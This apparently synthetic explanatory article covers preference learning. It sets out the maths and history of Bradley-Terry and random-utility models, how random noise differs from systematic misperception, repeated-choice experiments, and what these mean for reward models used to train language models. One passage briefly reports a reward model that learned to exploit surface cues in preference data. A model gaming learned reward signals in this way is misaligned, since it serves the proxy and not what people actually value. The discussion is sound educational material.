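# Random noise and systematic misperception in models that learn human preferences

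## What separates a random error from a misperception in a model of choice?

Preference learning means inferring what people value from the choices they make. Psychologists and statisticians have studied it since the 1920s, and companies that build language models now depend on it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two. Choices are imperfect evidence of what people value. A diner who sees the same menu twice may unpredictably order soup one day and salad the next. The same diner may also order the large portion every week and regret it every time. An observer who sees only the orders would like to ignore the first kind of error and correct for the second, which requires a model of choice that treats them as separate quantities.

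The basic quantity in such models is utility, a number for how much an option is worth to the person choosing. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on training language models with human feedback traces the idea to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a utility function, which gives each option a single number, can represent any preferences that satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence). Real choices violate these axioms, and the lecture slides *Preferences and How to Learn Them* give several reasons: people make mistakes or feel uncertain, their preferences may break an axiom outright, and pooled data mix people who want different things.

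Models of choice therefore predict probabilities. Their raw material is usually the pairwise comparison, in which a person sees two options and takes one. The choice probability is the share of occasions on which one option wins. To connect it to utility, suppose that the person acts on a perceived utility, which can depart from the true one:

$$\text{perceived utility} = V + b + e$$

- V is the true utility, the value the option has for the chooser by whatever standard the learner wants to recover. People disagree about the right standard, and the notation works with any of them.
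- b is the bias, or misperception: a steady difference between perceived and true utility that returns when the same choice comes up again under the same conditions.
- e is the noise, the part that varies from one occasion to the next and that nobody can predict from what the model observes.

By convention e averages zero, because any consistent lean in one direction would belong in b. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman explains noise with a person who measures the same line repeatedly with a very fine ruler and gets slightly different readings. Those differences are e. If the ruler were also missing its first millimetre, every reading would be a millimetre too long, and that extra millimetre would be b.

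The chooser takes the option with the higher perceived utility. Between options A and B, that means taking A whenever

$$(V_A - V_B) + (b_A - b_B) + (e_A - e_B) > 0$$

In this model, choice depends only on the difference in perceived value between the options. A person who overrates both options by the same amount therefore chooses exactly as an unbiased person would, so a bias affects a comparison only when it favours one option over the other.

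### The Bradley-Terry formula and reward models

Turning this inequality into a probability takes an assumption about the noise. The usual one gives the difference between the two noise terms a logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal. The result is the Bradley-Terry model, in which each option has a score s:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(s_A - s_B))}$$

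The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's score advantage grows. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) starts from an equivalent form, where each item has a positive strength and A's chance of winning is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The score is the logarithm of the strength. Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. An older alternative, the Thurstone-Mosteller model, uses a normal distribution instead of the logistic, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit data almost identically.

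Adding ten to every score in a Bradley-Terry model changes no prediction, so the scores have no natural zero. The model also assumes that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. Real preferences need not follow this rule. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) points out that when they don't, a fitted model may fail to recover the distribution of preferences in the data, although the fitting procedure still returns scores.

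If people act on V + b + e, the score that explains their choices is V + b, and the formula does not separate V from b.

A reward model for a language model is a Bradley-Terry model whose scores come from a neural network. In the standard method, as Lambert describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers take a language model and add a small output layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one number. They then train the network on pairs of answers, one marked by annotators as chosen and the other as rejected, so that the Bradley-Terry formula makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Finally, they train a language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)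 also treats the trained score as a proxy, not a measure of anything absolute.

### One pair of options, with and without a bias

Suppose A is truly better than B by 1, so V_A − V_B = 1. With noise alone, the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. The chooser picks A 73% of the time and mistakenly picks B the other 27%.

If the same chooser overvalues B by 1.5, the perceived difference averages 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, even though A is still better by 1 and the noise has not changed. The formula then gives the chooser only a 38% chance of taking A.

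A single choice of B is consistent with either random error or misperception. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Nesterak reports Kahneman's remark that nobody can identify noise in a particular judgement, because noise is a statistical property of many judgements. Suppose, then, that we treat many choices as votes and let the majority decide. The votes can come from one person on separate occasions or from many people who share the same V and b, as long as each vote has its own independent draw of e.

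| Number of votes | Chance that the majority picks A, noise alone | Chance that the majority picks A, B overvalued by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 38% |
| 11 | 95% | 20% |
| 101 | over 99.999% | 0.6% |

With noise alone, a majority of 101 votes picks B, the worse option, less than once in a million tries. With the bias, it picks B about 99% of the time. More votes correct the errors caused by noise, but they make the error caused by bias more likely because they bring the majority closer to people's mistaken perception.

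A bias smaller than the true gap distorts the distance between options without reversing their order. Had the chooser overvalued B by only 0.5, the perceived difference would still favour A by 0.5, A would win 62% of single votes, and a majority of 101 votes would get the ranking right about 99% of the time. The learner would still estimate A's lead at half its true size. That error may be harmless if the learner only has to pick the winner, but it may cause problems if the learner has to trade A against something else.

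Recent experiments with reward learning offer a rough counterpart to each column. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the researchers simulated Bradley-Terry noise on 300,000 comparisons, which left 33.6% of the labels different from their noiseless versions. The scaling trend that they had found with clean labels persisted, with a slightly looser fit, and they suspect that it takes more comparisons for the noise to average out. That noise had no steady lean, because the researchers built it that way. Human annotators come with no such guarantee. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) concerns a reward model trained on Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, an existing preference dataset, which learned to exploit surface cues in the answers. The cues really did predict which answer was the chosen one. More data from the same source would presumably have taught the model the cues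 more thoroughly, and the remedy in the paper is to change the weight of individual training pairs. (Calling such a cue a misperception presupposes that the annotators should not have favoured it, which the dataset alone cannot settle.)

According to Lambert, a single reward score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste with the annotator's psychology and culture, the interface, and the framing of the comparison. Some of these belong in V, but others look more like b, and the model learns those from the data just as easily.

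### Error as squared bias plus variance

A standard identity in statistics puts the two sources of error on one scale. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein build their book *Noise* (2021) around it:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

"Noise" in this equation is the standard deviation of the errors, so its square is their variance. Each error is b + e, and its square is b² + 2be + e². Over many occasions e averages zero, so the middle term does too, and the mean squared error is b² plus the variance of e.

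In the running example, the perceived difference between A and B has a bias of −1.5, which gives a squared bias of 2.25. The logistic distribution behind the Bradley-Terry formula has a variance of about 3.29, so the mean squared error of one perceived difference is about 5.54, and most of it is noise. Kahneman told Nesterak that he suspects noise is the more severe source of error in many situations, and that is true of a single judgement here. If someone could observe the perceived difference on 101 occasions and take the average, the variance would fall to 3.29/101, or about 0.03, but the squared bias would stay at 2.25, so nearly all the remaining error would come from bias.

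Measuring the two terms is difficult. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book, illustrates the difficulty with teams at a shooting range. One team's shots cluster tightly but land off centre, and another's scatter all around the bull's-eye. Someone who sees only the back of the target, which has no bull's-eye on it, can tell which team's shots scatter but not whether a tight cluster landed in the right place. A learner that has only choices is in the same position. It can detect that votes between A and B disagree, but the data don't include V, so it can't tell whether the votes are systematically off.

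The book's vocabulary can cause confusion because what it calls noise can include b as well as e. Its main subject is disagreement between people who should agree, such as judges sentencing for the same crime or underwriters pricing the same risk. Nesterak cites the book's case of an insurance company whose executives expected about 10% variability among underwriters, when the real figure was more like 55%. Some of that spread may come from underwriters who always quote high and others who always quote low. The company sees their disagreement as noise, but in the notation used here, an underwriter's steady tendency is that underwriter's b, since it recurs on every occasion. The book also has examples closer to e. Kahneman and colleagues report that when the same software developers estimated the completion time of the same task on two separate days, their figures differed by 71% on average.

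### What "irreducible" and "correctable" mean

People who work with these models often describe the random term as irreducible, meaning that it cannot be predicted from what the model observes. The choice may still have a cause, and more data can still help the model learn which option is better. After 101 votes in the unbiased case, a learner can be almost certain that A is better, but if it guesses that the 102nd vote will go to A, it will still have a 27% chance of being wrong, the same as for the first vote.

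Because the definition depends on what the model observes, the line between b and e can move without any change in the chooser. For example, an annotator might mark long answers down late in the afternoon. If the model has no record of the time, this variation looks random and ends up in e. Once the developers add the hour to the data, part of the variation becomes predictable, and "the same conditions" now includes the same hour. The effect recurs under those conditions, so it no longer counts as noise. It might belong in b, or in V if short answers really do serve a tired reader better.

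An error is correctable in advance when it is predictable and wrong by some stated standard. A person who reliably picks the option that suits them best is predictable, but there is nothing to correct. The learner cannot adjust in advance for a mistake that nobody could have predicted, and can only average over many such mistakes.

The overvaluation of B meets both conditions. A learner given its size could add 1.5 to the average perceived difference of −0.5 and recover the true difference of 1 from the same votes, even though most of them wrongly favored B. But the learner can't infer the 1.5 from the votes alone, because an unbiased chooser for whom B really is better by 0.5 would also pick A 38% of the time.

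## Why do Bradley-Terry and random-utility models treat the randomness as irreducible?

Preference learning took its models from psychology and economics. The psychologists wanted to measure impressions that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a piece of handwriting. The economists wanted to forecast, for example, how many people would drive to work and how many would take the bus. For both purposes it was enough to give each option one fixed number and treat everything else as random. In the notation used here, this number is the score, s = V + b. Neither group was trying to correct people's mistakes, so they had little reason to separate V from b.

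Most of these models are random-utility models: the chooser takes the option with the highest utility, and that utility has a random part.

### Thurstone, Bradley and Terry, and Luce

The oldest model dates from 1927. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, starts from the fact that an observer who compares the same two specimens on different occasions does not always prefer the same one. Each specimen evokes a reaction in the observer, which he calls the discriminal process (he leaves open whether it is psychical, neural, chemical or electrical), and this reaction fluctuates. The most common reaction gives the specimen its place S on the scale. The standard deviation σ of the reactions measures how ambiguous the specimen is. How often A beats B then depends on the distance between the scale values and on the two spreads:

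$$S_A - S_B = z\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

Here z is the point on the normal curve that matches A's share of wins (0 for 50%, 1 for 84%), and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations. When an observer is in a generous mood, both specimens seem better than usual, which makes r positive. Contrast between two grey patches can make r negative.

If every pair had its own r, each comparison would add one equation and one new unknown, and nobody could solve for the scale values. Thurstone therefore first held r constant, then set it to zero, and finally made all the spreads equal, which leaves a distance of 1.41σz. He thought this last version suitable for "rather coarse scaling" and expected a version that allowed small differences in spread to be more useful. The coarse version became the standard Thurstone-Mosteller model.

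S is the most common impression, whether or not it is right. If an observer always overrates slanted handwriting, the slant simply raises S. Thurstone comes close to this problem when he extends the method from one observer to a group. He considers the extension safe unless the group is split by "prejudices for or against particular elements of the specimen", because a divided group may not produce a single normal curve. A prejudice that everyone shares would move the curve's centre without changing its shape, so his condition would not exclude it.

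Bradley and Terry's 1952 model still gives each option a fixed number but leaves out the psychological account of how people choose. Its formula doesn't explain why the weaker option sometimes wins.

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the same formula from a condition on the choice probabilities themselves. His choice axiom requires the odds of choosing A over B to stay the same whatever else is on offer, a property also known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. To see where it leads, take any option R as a reference, assume that no probability is zero, and let v_A be the odds of A against R. When A, B and R are on offer together, the axiom makes A's share of the choices v_A times R's share, and B's share v_B times R's. The odds of A against B are therefore v_A/v_B. By the axiom again, the odds are the same when A and B are the only options, and since the two probabilities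 must add up to one,

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{v_A}{v_A + v_B}$$

Writing each v as exp(s) turns Luce's rule into the logistic formula. If v_A is 3 and v_B is 2, people choose A over B 60% of the time. Adding R, with v_R equal to 1, changes the shares of A, B and R to 50%, 33% and 17%, but the odds of A against B are still 3 to 2. Luce's derivation starts from the choice probabilities and includes no noise or error that could be corrected.

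### The logistic formula from Gumbel noise

Economists wanted to get back from Luce's probabilities to a chooser who maximises something. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, recounts how Jacob Marschak introduced Thurstone's and Luce's results to economics in 1960. Marschak and H. D. Block proved that some random-utility model lies behind every set of probabilities that obeys Luce's axiom, but their proof did not construct the noise. A. Marley later supplied a construction. Daniel McFadden, whose 1974 article on conditional logit analysis made the theory usable in econometrics, showed that if the noise terms are independent and share one distribution, that distribution has to be the one now usually named after Emil Gumbel. (McFadden's survey calls it the Weibull.)

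A standard Gumbel variable falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). Its density is bell-shaped, with a longer tail on the right. Its mean is about 0.58 rather than zero, but this offset is the same for every option, so it cancels when two options are compared.

Let the perceived utilities be s_A + e_A and s_B + e_B, with independent standard Gumbel noise, and write d for s_A − s_B. Hold A's noise fixed at some value x. The chooser takes A if e_B is below x + d, which has probability

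$$\exp(-e^{-(x+d)}) = \exp(-e^{-x}e^{-d})$$

A's noise can take any value, so the next step weights this probability by the Gumbel density at x, which is $e^{-x}\exp(-e^{-x})$, and adds up over all x:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x}\exp\left(-e^{-x}(1+e^{-d})\right)dx$$

Substituting t for $e^{-x}$ leaves an elementary integral:

$$\int_0^{\infty} \exp\left(-t(1+e^{-d})\right)dt = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

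This is the Bradley-Terry formula. With more than two options, each additional option j adds a term exp(−(s_A − s_j)) inside the bracket, and A's share becomes exp(s_A) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all options, as in Luce's model.

The weak point of the derivation is its assumption that the noise terms are independent, as the economist Gérard Debreu noticed in 1960. In McFadden's version of the problem, people split evenly between a pony and a bicycle, and then a second bicycle is added that differs only in colour. The formula now gives each option a third, so the pony's share falls. McFadden expects the pony to keep its half and the two bicycles to share the rest, because whatever makes a person prefer animals to machines counts against both bicycles, so their noise terms are correlated.

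The same trouble can arise with only two options. Suppose people nearly always choose a bicycle with a slightly better bell over an otherwise identical bicycle, but choose each bicycle over the pony about half the time. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce this pattern, because the choices involving the pony require the two bicycles to have nearly equal scores, while the choice between the bicycles requires very different ones. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, call the independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and propose a model with normally distributed noise terms that can be correlated across options.

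### What the random term has stood for

The derivation works for any noise with the right distribution, whatever its source, and different authors have assumed quite different sources.

Thurstone places the noise in perception, because the same option makes a different impression on the same person from one moment to the next. McFadden describes a related idea in which the person draws a new utility function on each occasion and maximises it. On that view, a diner who orders soup on Monday and salad on Tuesday made no mistake on either day, because what they wanted had changed.

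Economists have mostly attributed the randomness to the analyst's incomplete knowledge. In "The Structure of Random Utility Models" (1977), the econometrician Charles Manski traced it to four sources: unrecorded features of the options, unrecorded characteristics of the people, measurement errors, and stand-in variables used because the right ones were unavailable. In this account, the chooser discriminates perfectly between options, so the random term would vanish if the analyst knew everything that the chooser knows and wants.

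The randomness may also come from pooling people with different tastes. If each commuter has fixed tastes and always acts on them, commuters will switch from the bus to the car at different fares. The share of bus riders then falls smoothly as the fare rises, although nobody chooses at random. McFadden's retrospective in Access Magazine describes choice probabilities this way, as the product of a distribution of tastes. His survey points out that observing one person who draws a new utility function for each choice is formally equivalent to sampling people at random from a population and asking each of them once. He calls this appealing to an economist because the sampled people can all be perfectly rational.

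| Reading of the random term | What varies | Where the randomness lies | Is choosing the option with the lower score a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in perception | The impression an option makes | In the person | It can be |
| Fluctuating tastes | What the person wants at the time | In the person | No, V itself has moved |
| Unrecorded features | Circumstances the chooser sees and the analyst does not | In the observer's ignorance | No |
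| Differences between people | Whose choice the analyst happens to record | In the observer's ignorance | No |

The random term represents error only when it comes from noise in perception. A learner that averages over such errors gets closer to what a person values, but averaging over people with different tastes gives a compromise that may suit none of them. *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a Stanford textbook on machine learning from human preferences, likewise criticizes models that treat legitimate disagreement between groups as noise.

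One choice from each of many people cannot show which interpretation of the randomness is right. Asking the same person the same question again helps, because fixed tastes and unchanging circumstances produce the same answer twice, while fluctuating impressions can produce different ones. Experiments on repeated choice rely on this. Without repetition, an analyst can only test whether any random-utility model fits. McFadden gives the condition for three options. A consistent ranking can satisfy at most two of the statements "soup over salad", "salad over pasta" and "pasta over soup", so the probabilities of these three choices cannot add up to more than 2. If a group makes each of these choices 90% of the time, the probabilities add up to 2.7, which no mixture of rankings can explain. A misperception that adds a fixed b to each dish's value V always passes the test, however large b is, because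 V + b also ranks the dishes consistently.

### The assumptions that put the term beyond correction

The standard logit model (the name for the Gumbel version with any number of options) places three conditions on the noise. Bierlaire, in *Choice with multiple alternatives*, lists them for transport students: the terms are independent across options and across people, they all follow the extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution, and they all have the same scale. In addition, the noise must have no connection with the recorded features of the options. Together these conditions imply that

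$$E[e_A - e_B \mid \text{everything observed}] = 0$$

where E[...] is the average over many choices that look alike to the analyst. The best prediction of the noise is therefore always zero, which leaves nothing to correct in advance. The length of an answer, its author and the hour of the day are all equally useless for predicting the noise. The randomness is irreducible by assumption. Nobody found it to be so by looking at choosers.

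A steady misperception violates the condition above. In the earlier case, the chooser overvalues B by 1.5. This could happen because the chooser overrates an answer by 0.5 for every extra hundred words and B is 300 words longer. If the modeller takes the score to be V and leaves the misperception in the random term, that term is biased towards B by 1.5 every time, and anyone who counts the words can predict the bias.

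The modeller can make e unpredictable again, much as the model requires, by letting the score absorb the misperception. A Bradley-Terry model with a free score for every option does this automatically. The score then includes people's consistent mistakes about an option as well as their preference for it.

Sports statisticians have modelled one steady effect separately from team strength. Teams win more often at home, and Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, cite versions of the model that add a term for home-field advantage. Analysts can do this because they know where each match took place and agree that the venue is not part of a team's strength. There may be no such agreement that the length of an answer is separate from its quality.

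The same problem arises without the Gumbel assumption. *The ET Interview* (Tamer, 2018) covers Manski's 1975 estimator, which does not use it. Manski had noticed that independent, identically distributed noise implies that the option with the higher systematic utility is the more likely choice, so he looked for the utilities that would correctly predict as many choices as possible. This estimator would do no better with the chooser who overvalues B. That chooser takes A only 38% of the time, so a method that ranks options by their choice probabilities would put B first.

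Empirical work also casts doubt on the assumptions themselves. *Dissecting the random component of utility*, a review of empirical work on choice, concludes that the random part of utility is unlikely to be independent of the systematic part or to have the same spread across people, periods and places. Differences in spread matter even for an unbiased chooser, because the amount of noise determines the units in which a model measures utility.

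### Utility, noise scale and β

The derivation above used noise of a standard size. Let the noise instead be σ times a standard Gumbel variable. Dividing all the perceived utilities by σ leaves the chooser's decisions unchanged and brings the noise back to standard size, so the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(s_A - s_B)/\sigma\right)}$$

Choice probabilities depend only on the ratio of the score difference to the noise scale σ. An advantage of 1 with σ = 1 gives A 73% of the choices, and so does an advantage of 2 with σ = 2. No amount of choice data can distinguish these two cases. Statisticians would say that the ratio is identified, meaning that unlimited data would determine its value, but that the score difference and σ are not separately identified.

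The usual remedy is to set σ to 1 and read the scores in units of noise. Bierlaire cautions in *Derivation of the logit model* that the scale still exists even though the data cannot reveal it, and that modellers should remember this when they apply a model in a specific context. Suppose one annotator prefers A to B 73% of the time and another 88% of the time. The second may care about the difference twice as much or may judge with half the noise. A learner that fixes σ at 1 for both in effect assumes that the second cares more. The overvaluation of 1.5 in the running example is also measured in units of noise, so it would change fewer choices if the same chooser became more erratic.

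Thurstone had already described a version of this problem within a single scale. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens, each more ambiguous than the last. One gap between neighbours is 1.5 times as large as the other, but judges pick the better specimen 71% of the time in both pairs because the larger gap comes with more noise. An analyst who assumed that the noise was the same for every specimen would wrongly conclude that the gaps were equal.

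Models of human behaviour in AI usually write β for 1/σ and call it the rationality parameter:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta(V_A - V_B)\right)}$$

With more options, the probability of each is proportional to exp(βV). Physicists use an expression of this form, the Boltzmann distribution, for the chance that a system at a given temperature is in a state of given energy. A chooser who follows the formula is therefore called "Boltzmann-rational", and β corresponds to an inverse temperature. It is a standard assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from an agent's behaviour the reward function that the agent pursues. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it takes the best option ever more reliably. (Economists have also derived the formula from a chooser for whom attention is costly, in which case β reflects that cost.)

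β measures only one way a person can fall short of rationality, though its name suggests a general measure. Lowering β moves every choice probability towards 50%, but never past it while β stays positive. If A is truly better than B by 1, a Boltzmann-rational chooser picks A more than half the time at any level of noise, so it can't match the biased chooser, who picks A 38% of the time. A learner that keeps β positive can fit that 38% only by concluding that B is better.

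Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, treat random utility as one of several explanations for why people depart from rational choice. Their alternatives include a limit of discernment, below which a person can't tell two options apart, and conflicting utilities within one person, but neither of these is a systematic bias towards the wrong option.

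### Why modellers kept the logistic form

The models treat the randomness as irreducible largely because this makes computation easier. Manski told Tamer that everyone recognised from the start that the extreme-value assumption was "purely for computational convenience", and that McFadden was explicit about it. He recalls a letter in which McFadden was already discussing models whose coefficients vary between people, and he thinks McFadden saw logit as a beginning. The Stanford textbook describes the same choices as "not arbitrary" because they encode assumptions about human cognition. Both accounts can be right, because an assumption adopted for convenience is still an assumption about people once someone uses the model to interpret them.

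In the 1970s, the logit model was much easier to compute than a model with correlated normal noise. A logit probability needs only exponentials and a division. With correlated normal noise, each choice probability is an integral over several dimensions, and McFadden judged in his survey that the model was impractical to fit by standard methods with more than four options.

The Bradley-Terry model also needs few parameters. A hundred options form 4,950 pairs, each of which could have its own choice probability. As Fang and colleagues explain, the model replaces these probabilities with 99 free scores (the hundredth only sets the zero point of the scale). A learner can then predict the outcomes of comparisons that nobody has made.

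Fitting the scores is easy because the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the recorded choices, has a concave logarithm. Each choice of A over B contributes the logarithm

$$\ln P = -\ln(1 + e^{-d}), \qquad \frac{d^2 \ln P}{d(d)^2} = -P(1-P)$$

where d is again s_A − s_B. The second derivative is negative for every d, so the curve always bends downwards, and a sum of such curves has no false peaks. A simple hill-climbing procedure that reaches a peak has found the best scores, apart from the constant that can be added to all of them. At that peak, the number of wins that the model predicts for each option equals the number it actually won. An option that owes some of its wins to a misperception keeps them in the fitted model.

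These reasons matter less for today's reward models. The log-likelihood is still concave in the scores, but not in the weights of the neural network that computes them. Concavity is also no reason to prefer the logistic curve to Thurstone's normal curve, which has the same property. Normal noise doesn't require a multidimensional integral when only two answers are compared at a time. A developer could easily swap one curve for the other. Because the two usually fit almost identically, the scores would probably be much the same after rescaling and contain the same misperceptions.

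## How much of the variation in human choice is random?

An experimenter can measure how much a person's choices vary by asking the same question repeatedly. Most such studies use gambles, whose odds and payoffs stay the same each time. Mosteller and Nogee (1951) is a classic example. In 1969, Amos Tversky showed participants ten pairs of monetary gambles twenty times each, with decoy questions in between, and many gave different answers to the same pair. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) lists later replications, including Camerer (1989), Hey and Orme (1994), and Ballinger and Wilcox (1997). Rates differ between studies, but in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) conclude that almost everyone changes their choice on a repeated pair at least once, and that most people do so often.

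The standard design removes the obvious reasons for giving a new answer. Many experimenters withhold the outcomes of the gambles, so participants have nothing to learn from them, and pay for only one randomly drawn choice, so participants have no reason to spread their bets. Experimenters also space the repetitions far apart and don't announce them, which makes participants less likely to copy an earlier answer.

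Agranov and Ortoleva ran an experiment like this with 80 undergraduates in Los Angeles, who saw ten pairs of lotteries three times each in scattered order. One lottery was clearly better in six of the pairs, while in the other four, the "hard" questions, each lottery had its own appeal. One hard question offered a choice between a lottery with a 75% chance of 38 tokens and a 25% chance of 77, and a lottery with an even chance of 16 or 94 (20 tokens were worth a dollar). Ninety percent of the participants changed their answer to at least one question. Between 39% and 51% changed their answer to each hard question, compared with at most 6% for each of the others.

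These figures can be converted into choice probabilities. A person who picks A with probability p gives three identical answers with probability p³ + (1 − p)³, so they change at least once with probability 3p(1 − p). If every participant had the same p, a 45% rate of change would mean that they took their favourite lottery about 82% of the time, and that any two of their answers differed about 30% of the time. The conversion is rough because some people surely vary more than others. In a Bradley-Terry model, an 82% choice probability corresponds to a score difference of about 1.5.

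No single percentage describes how random people are, because the same participants were nearly perfectly consistent on easy questions and erratic on hard ones.

Some of this variation may arise because people have to choose exactly one option. A person who likes two options equally may pick one now and the other next time without any error in perception. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 participants choose as many options as they liked from menus of gift cards, with payments that discouraged them from including anything they liked less. When a menu had two options, they chose both 16% of the time. Of the 100 participants whose choices came close to maximising a utility function, 83% were indifferent between at least two of the options. However, exact ties are unlikely to explain the lottery results. Agranov and Ortoleva point out that indifference should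 be rare and confined to lotteries of nearly equal value, but their participants changed their answers often, and did so on questions where the expected values were several tokens apart.

### Do people vary their answers on purpose?

In another part of the experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva asked seven of the questions three times in a row, after telling participants they would. A person's tastes are unlikely to change within seconds, and nobody could have forgotten the previous answer. Even so, 71% of participants gave different answers to at least one question. When offered a simulated coin flip between the two lotteries for one token, 29% paid for it at least once. In a questionnaire afterwards, most of those who had varied their consecutive answers said they had done so deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify.

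The same thing seems to happen outside the laboratory. Agranov and Ortoleva's overview includes a study by Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker of a German clearinghouse for university admissions. Applicants had to submit several rankings of universities at the same time, and only one, drawn at random, would count. About 14% submitted rankings that contradicted each other, although they had no strategic reason to.

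A person who varies their choices on purpose values a mixture of A and B more than either option alone, so the variation is not a mistake. A model that gives each option a single utility cannot represent this preference, because it places the value of any mixture between the values of A and B. A learner using such a model would interpret the alternation as noise around two nearly equal utilities.

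The conclusion that most of the variation was deliberate assumes that a person's utility stays the same while a question is asked three times in a row, as Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge. If new noise enters each time the question is asked, even on consecutive repetitions, an ordinary random-utility model can also explain the results.

Later experiments favour the ordinary explanation, that people choose less consistently when the options are closer in utility. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) noticed that the original experiment used hard pairs with very small utility differences, easy pairs with very large ones, and none in between. The original analysis had found that utility differences explained little after controlling for whether a pair was hard or easy, but with such extreme pairs, difficulty and utility difference are almost the same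 variable. In a new experiment with many intermediate pairs, the researchers estimated each participant's utility function from one set of choices and used it to predict inconsistency in another. People contradicted themselves more often when the two utilities were closer, as the Bradley-Terry formula implies.

The same participants could also randomise openly, at no cost. If they had chosen inconsistently to get a mixture they wanted, the proportions in their repeated choices should have matched the mixtures they asked for. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues statistically rejected that hypothesis. In a further experiment, 221 participants could pay for a coin flip. They did so only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of them never did.

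*Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026) tested the desire for mixtures more directly with 900 online participants. Suppose someone puts 70% of the weight on one lottery and 30% on another. Adeney then offers a choice between the first lottery and this mixture. Someone who wanted the mixture should now choose it outright, whereas someone with an unsteady preference for the first lottery should lean towards that lottery again. About half of the initial answers put all the weight on one lottery. Of the rest, between 75% and 80% fitted an unsteady preference and fewer than 15% fitted a desire for mixtures. An unsteady preference is also the easier pattern to match by accident, so Adeney compared both results with what random answers would produce. Unsteady preferences were more common than this baseline and a desire for mixtures was less common.

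Some people like to randomise, especially when an experimenter openly offers the option. Even Agranov and Ortoleva describe this desire as only one cause of inconsistent choices, alongside changing preferences and mistakes. On the current evidence, a model that treats ordinary inconsistency as noise in choices between options with similar utilities will be right more often than not.

### Repeating identical trials to separate random from steady errors

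Repetition can also divide a person's errors into a random and a steady part, provided that the questions have right answers. Suppose that someone judges a quantity whose true value is T, and that each judgement is y = T + b + e. The experimenter presents exactly the same problem twice. T and b are the same both times, so they cancel when the experimenter subtracts one judgement from the other, and only noise remains. If the two noise terms are independent,

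$$\text{Var}(e) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{E}\left[(y_1 - y_2)^2\right]$$

Mean squared error is squared bias plus variance, so subtracting the noise variance leaves the squared bias. For example, if repeated judgements have an average squared difference of 16, the noise variance is half that, or 8. If their mean squared error is 44, the remaining 36, or 82% of the total, is squared bias. The bias can differ between problems, but it must recur when the same problem is repeated.

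Studies of perception and reasoning also distinguish systematic error from random error. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* recommends testing separately whether people use the wrong strategy and whether they carry out their strategy imprecisely, since either can happen without the other.

In 2016 Drugowitsch, Wyart, Devauchelle and Koechlin investigated where such errors arise. According to *Noise in Cognition*, participants saw a series of striped patches and had to combine the clues that the patches' orientations gave about the correct response. Noise could enter when participants perceived a patch, updated their view of each possible response, or made the final choice. To distinguish these sources, the researchers varied the number of clues and the number of possible responses. Noise in the updating accumulates with every clue and affects each possible response separately,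 while noise in the final choice enters only once. Almost all of the departure from ideal reasoning was consistent with noise in the updating.

This locates the errors but does not prove that they are random. A person who always combines the clues by a slightly wrong rule also makes errors at the updating stage. These errors may look random across different series of patches, because the rule produces a different error on each series. Showing the same series twice can distinguish a fixed rule from random noise, because a fixed rule produces the same error both times.

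The opposing view, presented by Beck and colleagues in "Not noisy, just wrong" (2012), is that much of the variability in people's responses comes from reasoning with false assumptions about the problem. *A Bayesian Attractor Model for Perceptual Decision Making* offers some support. Its model best fitted people's judgements of a noisy visual stimulus when it had them assume less noise in the stimulus than there was. The fit used average behaviour, so it cannot show whether a particular error would recur.

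Wrong reasoning can also make the random part larger. Suppose a person's impression of one clue fluctuates with a variance of 1. If the right weight for that clue is 0.5, the fluctuation adds 0.25 to the variance of the final judgement. A person who mistakenly gives the clue a weight of 1 adds 1, four times as much. The method correctly counts this extra variation as random because it does not recur on identical trials. But its cause is a steady mistake that training might correct. *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off*, a study of errors in human inference, likewise attributes some variability to oversensitivity to particular observations.

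The method requires the right answer, T, to calculate the mean squared error. Experimenters who show people striped patches know T, but preference data contain no independent record of the true value, V. Repeated choices can therefore separate random noise (e) from the sum of true value and systematic misperception (V + b), but they cannot separate V from b.

### When the votes come from different people

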